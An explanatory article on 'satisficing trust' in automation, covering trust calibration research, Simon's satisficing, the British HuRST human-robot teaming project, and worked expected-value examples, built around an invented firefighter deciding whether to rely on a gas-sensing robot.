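# Satisficing trust: settling for good-enough trust in automation under time pressure

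## Trust, reliance, calibration and satisficing

Satisficing trust is trust in an automated teammate that is sufficient to act on, whether or not it matches what the system can do. The concept of trust comes from research on automation, which holds that people should trust a machine as far as its abilities warrant and no further. The American economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. A British project on human-robot teams uses the combined term for the minimum trust a team needs for its current task (the team target). The term can also mean that a person stops assessing the automation because it seems good enough to act on (the stopping rule).

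### The firefighter's minute

A firefighter stands at the door of a room in a burning workshop, and someone may be inside. A robot that her crew has never worked with has driven through the room and reports no explosive gas. She has about a minute to decide whether to go in, but sampling the air properly with her own gas meter would take three minutes. This example is invented, as are the figures used with it below.

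*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions hold at the door, because she cannot see gas and she is the one who gets hurt if the report is wrong. Reliance is the act of depending on the automation, which in her case means walking in based on the report. Checking means spending time or attention to find out whether the automation is right. She could use her own meter, ask the robot's operator when the sensor was last tested, or send the robot back for another reading. She is under time pressure because she has less time than she would need to check the report fully.

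Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in automation into performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The firefighter has seen nothing of this robot's performance and doesn't know how its sensor works, so she can base her trust only on its purpose, which is to find gas.

People may trust a machine a good deal on the basis of its purpose alone. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) revise Lee and See's model for newer, more sociable machines. They argue that people who have no evidence about a machine's abilities commonly assume it works perfectly, and that this blind faith does not return once they have seen it make an error. People tend to be warier of human strangers, except when circumstances push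 them into swift trust, the provisional trust that people without a shared history assume at the start. If they are right, the firefighter will probably begin with too much trust in the machine rather than too little. But this is a generalisation, and Lee and See report counterexamples, such as the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers outright.

### Calibration

Whether her trust is too high or too low depends on what the robot can do. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. Calibrated trust matches those capabilities, overtrust exceeds them, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of them. They link overtrust to misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, and undertrust to disuse, in which people reject capabilities that would have helped them.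 The mill operators illustrate disuse. For misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours.

Some numbers help. Suppose that the robot has reported 100 rooms free of gas, and that 90 of them really were. A firefighter who expects about 90 such reports in 100 to be right has calibrated trust. A colleague who expects 99 overtrusts the robot: he is braced for one bad room in a hundred and will walk into ten. Another who expects 60 undertrusts it, and will avoid or laboriously sample rooms in the belief that 40 of them hold gas, when 10 do. (Turning trust into an expected success rate is a simplification. Lee and See treat trust as partly a feeling, and feelings don't come in percentages.)

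Calibration determines how far to believe the report, but not how much belief is enough. The firefighter with perfectly calibrated trust knows that one in ten rooms reported "clear" holds gas, and she may well decide that this is far too many.

Lee and See add two further properties, because trust can be accurate on average but wrong in nearly every case. One is resolution, or how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. For example, a crew member might work with three robots whose "clear" reports are right 60, 80 and 95 times in 100, but expect them to be right 77, 78 and 80 times. His average expectation equals their average performance, but because he sees almost no difference between the robots, he overtrusts the worst by 17 points and undertrusts the best by 15.

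The other property is specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the machine. With high functional specificity, the firefighter might trust the robot's map of the room and doubt its gas sensor. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the robot's capability, including those caused by its surroundings. Suppose 60 of the 100 rooms were dry and the robot was right about 59 of them, while 40 were full of steam and it was right about 31. Its overall success rate is still 90 per cent, but it is 98 per cent in dry rooms and about 78 per cent in steam. A firefighter who expects 90 per cent in every room will overtrust the robot in steam. When she is about to enter a room, the average matters less than how the robot does in similar rooms.

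### What reliance and self-ratings leave open

If she goes in, she relies on the robot, but on Lee and See's account that does not show that she trusts it. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Other researchers have defined trust as a behaviour, as the vulnerable state that a behaviour brings about, or as a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See instead borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, the person's confidence in her own skill, the effort of engaging the machine and the time available can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have long enough to switch it on.

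People can also act in line with an automated report that they barely trust. The firefighter may think the robot's report is little better than a guess and still go in because she can hear someone shouting or because her commander has ordered it. An observer who recorded only that she entered after a "clear" report would count this as reliance and might wrongly interpret it as trust. Similarly, the *Royal Majesty*'s day of drifting off course is good evidence that the crew relied on the navigation system and did not check it well enough. It is plausible that they also overtrusted it, but this is an inference about their state of mind.

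Experiments that Lee and See review show that people's reliance on automation does not always match their trust in it. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones, even though their self-reports suggested that they preferred automated aids. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant and let them hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Although the pump behaved the same way in both cases, participants' trust was more closely related to their decision to hand over when they thought they were dealing with a machine. With the supposed human, the decision also depended on how they imagined that others saw them.

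How closely people check automation can also differ from what their trust in it would suggest. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a complacency questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more trusting group detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and the less trusting group only 18.7 per cent, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. Because the questionnaire measured a general disposition rather than trust in the particular system, the result doesn't show that trusting a given machine makes people check it more, but it does make it hard to infer how much someone checks from their trust score.

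Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not get around the difficulty. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 users of AI in South Korea, each of whom rated a system of their own choosing. The survey asked whether users believed that their trust matched the system's performance and that they could tell when to trust it. People who trusted their system more thought they were better calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.631), and people who thought they were better calibrated said they relied on it more (0.600). Careful judges would produce this pattern, but so would people who overtrust their software and believe they are well calibrated. Rehman acknowledges that self-assessed calibration may differ from actual calibration, which can only be measured with independent evidence of how the system performs.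 In the firefighter's case, that evidence is the record of the 100 rooms, and her own sense of being a good judge of robots is no substitute for it.

### Satisficing

Calibration is a demanding standard, and the firefighter has only a minute to meet it. Simon's work concerns what people do when they cannot meet a standard of rationality.

His target was the "economic man" of textbook theory. As Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), laid out, a chooser of this kind must know the possible outcomes of every option, attach a definite value to each outcome, rank all of them consistently and, in the usual version, know their probabilities as well. Then he picks the option with the highest expected value. That is optimising. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these computations in a choice of any complexity. He proposed to start instead from a chooser with limited knowledge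 and limited capacity to compute, an approach that became known as bounded rationality. (The label has since spread: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality.)

Simon illustrated satisficing with a person selling a house. The seller divides prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the line at, say, $15,000, instead of valuing every possible price. Simon called this line the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller accepts the first that reaches the line. Simon agreed that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but the two offers may never be available together. The seller has to accept or refuse the $16,000 before knowing whether a better offer will come. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business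 Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to two papers of 1955 and 1956 and described it similarly, with the chooser forming an aspiration as to how good an alternative to look for and ending the search on finding one that meets it.

The appendix to the 1955 paper shows how an optimiser could sell the house. On any day, the lowest price the seller should accept is the price she can expect if she waits and chooses optimally afterwards, so the calculation works backwards from the deadline. Suppose she has three days left and must sell by the third. Each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. If she waits until the third day, she can expect $15,000 on average. On the second day she should therefore refuse $12,000 and accept $15,000 or $18,000, which gives an expected price of (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) ÷ 3, or $16,000. Her minimum on the first day is therefore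 $16,000. The minimum falls as the deadline approaches because she has fewer chances left to get a better offer.

The calculation requires the seller to have nearly complete information about the offers that later days will bring. Simon's more bumbling seller has no such information. He starts with a high price, watches what offers come in, and moves the price up or down until he gets one he will accept, without calculating any probabilities. More generally, aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they aren't. Simon allowed that adjusting aspirations this way might in the long run be equivalent to optimal choice once search costs are counted, but he thought it more important that people could actually do it.

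Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of searching needed. Simon tried a related procedure on two chess positions, looking for a good move rather than the best one. He needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations, although there are about 10^24 legal ones sixteen moves ahead, eight by each player.

Simon's rule can be applied to the firefighter as it was to the seller. In its formal version, the rule is to look for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Going in fails this test as long as there may be gas, and staying out fails it if someone is dying inside. Simon's paper describes several ways forward. She can gather information to narrow down what each option might lead to, for example by checking the robot's report. She can look for new options, such as venting the room from outside. Or she can lower her aspiration level. The first two take time and the third takes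 none, so a person with one minute is under pressure to lower the standard that protects her.

Her aspiration level corresponds to a trust threshold, the level of trust at which she would proceed. Lee and See come close to making this connection. They cite Simon to argue that accounts of trust as pure calculation probably overstate what people can compute, and they describe trust as a way for people to make decisions about automation they cannot fully understand.

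Satisficing fits a house sale better than a gas report, however. The seller can see whether an offer of $15,000 meets the minimum, but a report of "no gas" looks the same whether the robot is right 98 times in 100 or 60. The firefighter can tell whether her trust has reached her threshold, but she can't tell from the report whether the robot is reliable enough to justify that trust. To calibrate her trust, she would need a record of the robot's performance or time to watch it work in similar rooms, and she has neither.

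## Sufficient trust as a team's target

The phrase "satisficing trust" comes from a British research project called Satisficing Trust in Human-Robot Teams, or HuRST. The project grew out of a May 2022 workshop on robots for national security, according to the University of Bristol's *Satisficing trust in human-robot teams*. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body that funds British university research, ran the workshop and then funded the project with a grant of £1.2 million (Webb and Hunt, 2026, *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*). Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham led the group, which included researchers from Birmingham, Bristol, Loughborough and University College London in fields from robotics to criminology. The University of Bristol lists the project as finished and says it ran from 1 February 2023 to 31 January 2026.

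Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) wanted people and robots to search large areas together, faster and more safely than people do now. In *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, they expected trust in such a team to vary with the situation each member faces. They defined satisficing as obtaining "a minimally acceptable level to progress a team's mission".

This definition describes a goal for the team, not a habit of operators. It doesn't imply that the firefighter at the door stops assessing the robot once it seems good enough. She could keep checking the robot at every opportunity even as her team reaches the required level of trust, or stop before the team gets there.

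It also differs from Simon's use of "satisficing", and Hunt and colleagues don't cite him. Their approach shares his minimum standard but not the search for an option that meets it. Simon's house seller lowers the asking price when no offer reaches it, whereas a HuRST team whose trust falls short first tries to raise it to the required level.

### Three estimates for each pair

A team can only aim for a level of trust if it can estimate its current level. Questionnaires work for people, but Hunt and colleagues wanted a definition that robots could use too. They took one from Lewis and Marsh's *What is it like to trust a rock?* (2022). Lewis and Marsh treat trust as a heuristic, or shortcut, that people use in many kinds of situation, and offer a general model of how people might decide to trust AI and other artefacts for specific purposes.

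The HuRST version has three elements. Capability is whether a teammate is the right one for a given task in the present situation. Predictability is whether the teammate's actions fit the team's goals and principles and suit the circumstances. Integrity is whether the teammate acts to support the team and those principles. The firefighter might ask whether the robot can detect gas in steam, whether it will keep to the search pattern it was given, and whether it will come when she calls or carry on with its own mapping.

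Each member of the team holds these three estimates about each of the others. The firefighter's estimates of the robot are separate from the robot's estimates of her, so a team of n members has n(n − 1) such relationships and 3n(n − 1) estimates. A team of one firefighter and two robots has 18 estimates, and a team of five has 60. Members base their first estimates on whatever they have, such as past experience with a teammate or an impression from its appearance, and revise them as they watch tasks succeed or fail. The firefighter's resulting trust can still be called an attitude, while the robot's "trust" is a set of stored numbers.

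Hunt and colleagues treat integrity as a property of actions, not character. Suppose a robot saves its battery instead of scanning another room. This "selfish" choice is neutral if nobody needs the scan, but it counts against the robot if a teammate is waiting for it. The record of such judgements becomes the robot's reputation, so a teammate can judge its integrity without a theory of what goes on in its "mind".

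Under the HuRST scheme, however, humans and robots would judge integrity by different standards. A robot compares an action with the team's goals and codified legal principles, while a human also considers values. Hunt and colleagues give the example of defusing a bomb. Legal principles might require the team to defuse it without loss of life, but social values might favour accepting one death to save many others. They doubt that anyone can codify such values well enough for a machine to apply them, and leave the judgement to people.

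The project's participants disagreed about whether integrity belongs in the model. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who had just searched a space with two robots. Most chose capability as the most important element. About a quarter chose integrity, but many questioned whether the idea made sense for a human-robot team.

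The elements were also awkward to measure. Milivojevic and colleagues assumed that completing more shared tasks indicated higher integrity and completing more tasks alone indicated lower integrity. But they acknowledged that solo tasks might also demonstrate capability, so the same act could raise one element and lower another. They treated sending many messages to the robots as a possible sign of uncertainty, and so of low predictability. These measures all count behaviour and do not measure trust directly. Calling a robot over to share a task is reliance, and messaging it repeatedly may be a form of checking.

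### When the task requires more trust

Hunt and colleagues consider a team to have satisficed trust when the necessary combination of estimates reaches a certain threshold. The threshold varies with the task, and only the members who take part in the task count towards it. If the firefighter and one robot are searching a room, her having little trust in a second robot parked outside needn't matter.

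The working hypothesis for the team as a whole is that the weakest component limits system-wide trust. For example, suppose a task needs three robots and requires a trust level of 0.6 on an invented scale from 0 to 1. If the firefighter's trust in the robots is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average of 0.7 would be enough. Under the hypothesis, however, trust in the team is only 0.4, so it should not proceed.

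The rule is sensible when every robot has to do its part, though even then it may be too lenient. If two robots must both succeed, and each independently does so 90% of the time, the pair will succeed only 81% of the time. The rule is too strict when robots can replace one another. For example, a crew with two robots sampling the same air could ignore the one it distrusts and rely on the other. Hunt and colleagues report no test of the hypothesis.

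They don't say how to combine capability, predictability and integrity within a single relationship either. If one robot scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on these, the firefighter would go ahead using the average but hold back using the minimum.

A team can fall below its threshold without any loss of trust. Suppose the firefighter's trust in her robot stays at 0.7 throughout the mission. The robot first maps an empty part of the workshop. The crew requires trust of 0.5 for this task, since an error in the map would delay them by a few minutes, so her trust is 0.2 above the threshold. Then the robot's camera picks up someone lying on the floor of the next room, and the robot has to establish whether she can enter without inhaling gas. The crew requires 0.9 for that, so her trust is now 0.2 too low, although the robot has done nothing wrong.

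Webb and Hunt emphasise cases like this because much research on human-robot teams deals with trust repair, meaning what a robot should do after it makes a mistake. The usual remedies include apologies and explanations, but this robot has made no mistake.

The crew can try to close the gap by raising the firefighter's trust, for instance by having the robot take a second reading or by showing her how its sensor has done in similar rooms. It can also reduce the trust that the task requires. Webb and Hunt propose to do this through variable autonomy, where control can pass between human and machine during a task. An operator outside might take over the robot, position the sensor and interpret the readings. The firefighter would then depend on the robot only to carry the sensor, and trust of 0.7 might be plenty for that. The crew could also give the whole job to a colleague with a gas meter.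 For some morally difficult decisions, Webb and Hunt think the requirement will be too high for any robot to meet, and a person will have to take over.

Reducing the requirement in this way can leave the firefighter's protection unchanged, because the crew asks less of the robot. If the commander instead lowered the standard to 0.7 just because time was short, trust would also meet the requirement, but the firefighter would bear the extra risk.

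### The ladder of trust

Team members need a way to use changes in trust when they decide who does what. The project uses the metaphor of a ladder for this, which Baber, Waterson and colleagues first presented at a 2023 conference in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024). A teammate moves up or down the ladder as its trust score changes, and its position can affect which jobs it gets. If the teammate best suited to a job has a low trust rating from the others, it might be better to choose the next most suitable, as long as that teammate will also keep within moral and legal limits.

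Baber and colleagues illustrated the idea with a computer simulation in which four software agents explore a maze. The agents start in the same corner and navigate by keeping the left or right "hand" on a wall. One is a leader, one collects tokens, one looks for gates to pass through and one is "neutral". Red squares are tokens to the collector but traps to the other agents, which stay stuck until a teammate changes the square's colour. In one version, the team's goal is to find the shortest route by which everyone escapes, and the easiest way to do that is to follow the leader. An agent's own goals may conflict with the team's. The collector can delay the team by making a detour for tokens, and an agent that stops to free a trapped teammate delays its own progress.

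An agent scores 3 for a function it can perform without help, 2 if it can perform it but not with complete reliability, 1 if it can do only part of it and needs support, and 0 if it can't do it. Baber and colleagues assigned the scores as follows.

| Function | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
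| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Each agent received a separate score for how much support it could give to others, with totals of 2 for the leader, 3 for the collector, 2 for the gate-user and 5 for the neutral agent.

The individual scores are more useful than the totals. The collector and the neutral agent both total 9, but the neutral agent is the better prospect for an agent stuck in a trap, because it scores 3 for helping teammates and the collector scores 1. Baber and colleagues interpret a low total as a sign that an agent may be less flexible. That seems right, because the total measures versatility, but it is a poor guide to how far to trust the agent with a particular job. Adding the scores also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 2 to 3, although the scale only ranks the levels.

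The simulation does show that a designer can represent roles, abilities and conflicting goals in a program, and that different configurations lead to different decisions and outcomes. Baber and colleagues also say that a composite measure of capability, predictability and integrity rose and fell during the mission, in line with the metaphor. They give no formula for it and no figures for its movements, and a score built from changing inputs can be expected to change anyway.

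The simulation had no human participants, so it is not evidence about human trust, checking or reliance. The scores reflect the researchers' assumptions about what each agent can do. Baber and colleagues also did not compare teams that used the ladder with teams that didn't, so it is unknown whether assigning jobs by trust would speed up escape from the maze.

### Updating the estimates

Hunt and colleagues propose a more formal way to revise estimates during a mission. Each agent keeps a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked nodes that represent things such as a task, a goal, a location or a teammate's reputation. Each node has several possible states, such as "achieved" and "not achieved" for a goal, and each state has a probability. The links represent causal influence, so news about a task changes the probabilities for the goal it serves.

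Their example is a goal with two tasks, to which experts have given weights of 9 to 1. At the start, the probability of "achieved" is 0 per cent. When an agent completes the heavier task, the network adds 90 points, so the probability of "achieved" becomes 0 + 90 = 90 per cent and that of "not achieved" falls to 10. Completing the lighter task would add the other 10 points. In symbols,

P(R_i) = P(R_{i−1}) + f(w_c)

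where P(R_i) is the probability of a state after event i, P(R_{i−1}) is its probability before the event, and f(w_c) is the amount that the experts' weighting adds or subtracts in context c.

This is simple enough to run on a robot during a mission, but its accuracy depends on the weights. It is also doubtful whether 90 per cent is a probability here. If the goal requires both tasks and a collapsed ceiling has made the lower-weighted one impossible, the team will not achieve the goal, however much of the work it does. The figure is easier to understand as a measure of progress.

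Progress towards a goal isn't trust in a teammate, so the network needs a further step, from a teammate's record to a prediction of what it will do next. Hunt and colleagues use conditional probability for this. The formula they print is faulty, because its right-hand side works out as the probability of B when it is meant to give the probability of A. The standard rule is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B)

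or, in words, the probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B. Applied to the firefighter's robot, which was right about 31 of the 40 steamy rooms in its record of 100, the rule gives 0.31 ÷ 0.40, or about 78 per cent, against 90 overall. A network that made this adjustment whenever the robot entered a steamy room would give its teammates the temporal specificity that Lee and See describe. It would need the record of those rooms first, and a team that has just met its robot doesn't have one.

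In Webb and Hunt's later design, each robot keeps two networks, one for its trust in its teammates and one for their trust in it. The robot would infer their trust from signs such as how often people delegate tasks to it, watch it closely or override it. These are signs of reliance and checking, which can differ from trust, as the experiments reviewed by Lee and See show.

### How much is enough?

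The largest gap in the HuRST work is the lack of a method for setting the threshold. Hunt and colleagues refer to estimates reaching "a certain threshold" without saying how to set it. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on the conditions under which control should change hands, possibly with quantifiable thresholds, but they don't explain how to calculate them. Their one numerical illustration is that, in a team of five, a communication network with an average of fewer than 1.5 links per member might count as "sparse". That cut-off helps to classify evidence about how cohesive the team is, but a commander can't use it to determine how cohesive the team has to be before it enters a burning building.

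The need for a second number was already known. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) had set out a formal account of trust that a programmer could build into an artificial agent so that it could base decisions on trust. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of Marsh's later online textbook, distinguishes how much trust someone has in a situation from how much they need, and connects the two with a "cooperation threshold". The three elements that HuRST took from Marsh's work with Lewis help determine only how much trust someone has.

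In the example of the person on the floor, the firefighter's decision depended on how much trust the crew required. The requirement of 0.9 was invented, and nothing in the HuRST papers would show whether it was too high or too low. With a requirement of 0.6, the same firefighter, with the same trust in the robot, would have gone straight in. To choose between those figures, the crew would have to weigh the harm of a wrong report against the harm of waiting, and consider what else it could do in the time. Hunt and colleagues assign no value to time, even though a second reading or a change of operator might use up the minute the firefighter has.

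It is also unsettled whose standard should count. Webb and Hunt include commanders and other stakeholders away from the scene among the people whose trust matters. A commander answerable for the whole crew may require more trust than the firefighter does, or less. The weakest-component hypothesis doesn't resolve this, because it compares levels of trust, not the levels that different people require.

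The idea is also hard to test without a threshold fixed in advance. An observer can say that trust was sufficient if the firefighter goes in and insufficient if she stays out, so the idea fits either outcome. Her going in might not mean that trust was sufficient, since people sometimes act on a report they barely trust. A fair test would set the required level of trust beforehand, measure trust separately from the decision to proceed, and check whether teams above that level did better than teams below it. The project's experiment with two robots measured how trust changed when communications failed but did not measure how much trust the search required.

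A team may choose a good threshold but misjudge whether the robot meets it. Suppose the crew decides that a "clear" report must have at least an 85 per cent chance of being right. A firefighter who knows only the robot's overall record will put the chance at 90 per cent and go in, but if the room is full of steam, the true chance is about 78 per cent.

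## When it pays to stop checking the automation

A crew that doubts a robot's reports can test the robot, but the test takes time that the crew may need for the rescue. Simple arithmetic shows when the test is worth it. In a related analysis, Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman (2000) used expected values to work out whether a person or a machine should handle a simple failure-detection task. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe that analysis as a guide to the best choice, not an account of how people choose. The same is true of the calculation below.

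### Rely, act alone or check

This example and its numbers are invented. A fire service owns equal numbers of two kinds of gas-sensing robot that look alike. One kind gives a correct reading in 95 per cent of rooms and the other in 75 per cent. An operator outside a burning building has one of these robots, doesn't know which kind, and must decide whether the crew can enter a room. A wrong decision counts as a loss of 100 units, whether it sends someone into gas or keeps rescuers out of a safe room. The operator can rely on the robot's report, ignore it and use his own judgement, or first take time to check which kind of robot he has.

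Suppose a user's robot is equally likely to be one that is right 95 per cent of the time or one that is right 75 per cent of the time. If he relies on it without checking, he will be right (95 + 75) ÷ 2 = 85 per cent of the time, with an expected loss of 15 units. If he is right only 70 per cent of the time on his own, his expected loss without the robot is 30 units. Relying on the robot is better whichever one he has, because even the worse one is right five percentage points more often than he is. Learning the robot's reliability would not change his decision, so he has no reason to test it, even if testing took no time or effort.

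A more experienced operator is right 85 per cent of the time on her own. Without a test, she does equally well by relying on the robot or acting alone. If she knew which robot she had, she could rely on the better one and act alone with the worse one, raising her expected accuracy to (95 + 85) ÷ 2 = 90 per cent. That would save 5 units on average, so she should spend no more than 5 units on a test.

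Suppose she can find out for certain in 20 seconds, by exposing the sensor to a canister of known gas. If each second of delay costs 0.1 units, the test costs 2 units and leaves her 3 better off. At 0.4 units a second it costs 8 and leaves her 3 worse off. She breaks even at 0.25. In general, a test is worth making if

L × (A_with − A_without) > c × t

where L is the cost of a wrong decision, A_with and A_without are the expected accuracy with and without the test, c is the cost of a second's delay and t is the length of the test in seconds.

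The left-hand side depends heavily on the operator's fallback, meaning how well she would do without the robot.

| Operator's accuracy alone | Best choice without the test | Accuracy without the test | Accuracy with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Rely | 85% | 85% | 0 units |
| 80% | Rely | 85% | 87.5% | 2.5 units |
| 85% | Either | 85% | 90% | 5 units |
| 90% | Act alone | 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 units |
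| 95% | Act alone | 95% | 95% | 0 units |

Testing the robot is most useful when an operator can hardly decide whether to rely on it or on herself. Experts and novices have equally little reason to test it, because an expert should ignore the robot and a novice should rely on it.

An operator's decision to skip the test is therefore poor evidence that they trust the automation. The 70 per cent operator may suspect that he has the worse robot and still be right to rely on it without checking.

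### Stopping after three correct reports

An operator who makes this calculation weighs the benefit of more information against what she gives up to get it, so she isn't satisficing. A satisficer sets a standard for the robot, much like Simon's aspiration level, and stops checking when the robot meets it. The standard might be three correct reports in a row from rooms the crew has already checked with its own gas meters.

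The better robot will pass with a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.857, and the worse one with a probability of 0.75³, or about 0.422. Since the two kinds were equally likely to begin with, the chance that a robot which passes is the worse one is

0.422 ÷ (0.857 + 0.422) = 0.33

So the satisficer accepts the robot with about a 33 per cent chance that it is the bad one, down from 50 per cent before the three reports. He would need 13 correct reports in a row to get the chance below 5 per cent.

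Whether 33 per cent is too high depends on how accurate the operator is without the robot. The three-report rule is the same for every operator, and a robot that passes it will be right about 88 per cent of the time on average. That is good enough for an operator who is right 85 per cent of the time alone. An operator who is right 90 per cent of the time should wait for five correct reports, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time doesn't need any.

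The rule is still useful for some operators. If the operator who is 85 per cent accurate on her own relies on a robot that passes and otherwise acts alone, her expected accuracy rises to about 87.2 per cent. That is 2.2 of the 5 percentage points she would gain from the canister test, and it takes no extra work if the crew was going to sample those rooms anyway.

She also avoids a calculation that she probably couldn't do. She would need to know how reliable both robots are, how likely she is to have each one, how accurate she is herself and how much a second's delay matters, and nobody at a fire has these figures. A fire service could estimate them beforehand and give its operators a simple standard, such as five correct reports. They would still be satisficing, but the standard would be based on those estimates.

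### When settling is reasonable

A short deadline is the most obvious reason to settle for good-enough trust. If the crew has 15 seconds, a 20-second test is useless. A deadline can also make the fallback, the operator's own judgement, less accurate. An operator who is right 85 per cent of the time when she can study the camera images might be right only 70 per cent of the time when she has to glance at them. The value of the test then falls from 5 units to 0, so she would have no reason to test the robot even if she had time.

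Sometimes a person has no time to decide. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, used probability to analyse different ways of dividing responsibility between human and computer. The analysis, which accounted for people distrusting a computerised warning or misreading the situation, concluded that it is unwise to insist on human control in every case. Inagaki and Furukawa (2004), in *Computer Simulation for the Design of Authority in the Adaptive Cruise Control*, likewise argue that the human need not always have final authority. It was unclear whether people would accept automation that can make its own decisions when time is critical, so Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied trust in such automation in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*.

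Checks can have other drawbacks. The firefighter who samples the air for three minutes spends those minutes beside a room that might explode, and an operator who watches one robot closely may neglect another. A check that leaves doubt, like the three reports, also justifies less time, risk and attention than one that settles the matter.

Settling also makes more sense when operators would perform poorly without the automation, but they have to recognise that they would. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. They used it more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. In the first experiment, a warehouse management task, a heavier workload changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of the automation. An operator who becomes less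 accurate under pressure may therefore stay just as confident and use the automation no more than before. Patton also notes that people often reject correct recommendations, making joint performance less accurate than the automation alone. In the example, an operator who is right 70 per cent of the time and overrules the robot in a randomly chosen third of rooms would cut joint accuracy from 85 per cent to 80.

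Checking is less valuable when the crew can reverse an error. If firefighters can back out of a gas-filled room unharmed, the penalty for a wrong decision might be 20 units instead of 100. The canister test would then save the 85 per cent operator only 1 unit, less than the 2 units lost to delay at the lower delay penalty.

Outside assurance has a similar effect. Suppose maintenance records make this operator 95 per cent sure that she has the better robot. She can expect 94 per cent accuracy if she relies on it, and the test would add only half a percentage point. Someone has still checked the robot, but at the depot, where a 20-second delay hardly matters. The assurance covers only the conditions tested, so a test in dry air may be a poor guide to how the robot performs in steam.

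These figures are for a single decision. If the operator will use the same robot in 20 rooms, one test could save her up to 100 units, which would easily justify the 8 units it takes. She has much less reason to settle early with a robot she will use all day.

### When settling is dangerous

A good record is weak evidence that a machine is free of rare, severe failures. Suppose a robot misses an explosive mixture once in 1,000 rooms, and an explosion causes a loss of 100,000 units. The average loss from this defect is 100 units per room, compared with 5 from the ordinary mistakes of the better robot. Yet the defective robot has about a 90 per cent chance of checking 100 rooms without showing the defect. An operator who stops checking after three correct reports has learned almost nothing about the most damaging failure, and would learn little more from 100 correct reports.

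Much shorter records can also falsely reassure people. Aerossurance's *Complacency* describes a near miss on the railway near Doncaster in 2015, which involved no automation. The track workers had walked back from their work site while trains were running, and because nothing had happened, they assumed they could safely do the same after lunch.

Correlated errors are another danger, because the figure of 33 per cent assumes that the three reports are independent. If all three came from one dry corridor, where the robot was bound to be right every time or wrong every time, they count as one report, and the chance that the operator has the worse robot rises to 0.75 ÷ (0.95 + 0.75), or 44 per cent. Checking against a second robot with the same sensor may not help much, since steam that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

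Settling is also risky when the operator gets no feedback. If a false "gas" report keeps the crew out of a safe room, the operator may never find out, so he can't count the mistake. The problem is just as bad for an operator who settles on rejecting the robot. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe at any time from automation that they can judge only while using it, such as a photocopier's automatic sorter. Radar is the first kind, because air traffic controllers can see how it is working even when they don't accept its information. When Gao and Lee simulated both kinds, faults drove the simulated operators to manual control in each case. After the faults ended, operators who could still observe the automation were more likely to return to it, because the others couldn't see that it had recovered.

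### Gao and Lee's threshold

Gao and Lee built their simulation to describe how people switch between automatic and manual control over time. Lee had complained in *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics* (2001) that traditional theories of decision-making describe the outcome of a decision but not the vacillation before it. To include that vacillation, Gao and Lee extended decision field theory, a mathematical account of how a preference builds up until a person acts on it.

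In their model, an operator has a belief about the automation's capability and another about her own. Her trust moves part of the way towards the first belief at each step:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε

Here T(n) is trust at step n, B(n) is her current belief about the automation, s sets how quickly trust responds, and ε is random variation. Her self-confidence, SC, follows her belief about her own ability in the same way. Her preference for the automation is the difference between the two:

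P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

An operator switches from manual control to the automation when P, her trust in the automation minus her confidence in herself, rises above a threshold, θ. She switches back when P falls below −θ, and in between she stays with whichever she is using. She may therefore trust the automation highly and still not use it, because she trusts herself almost as much.

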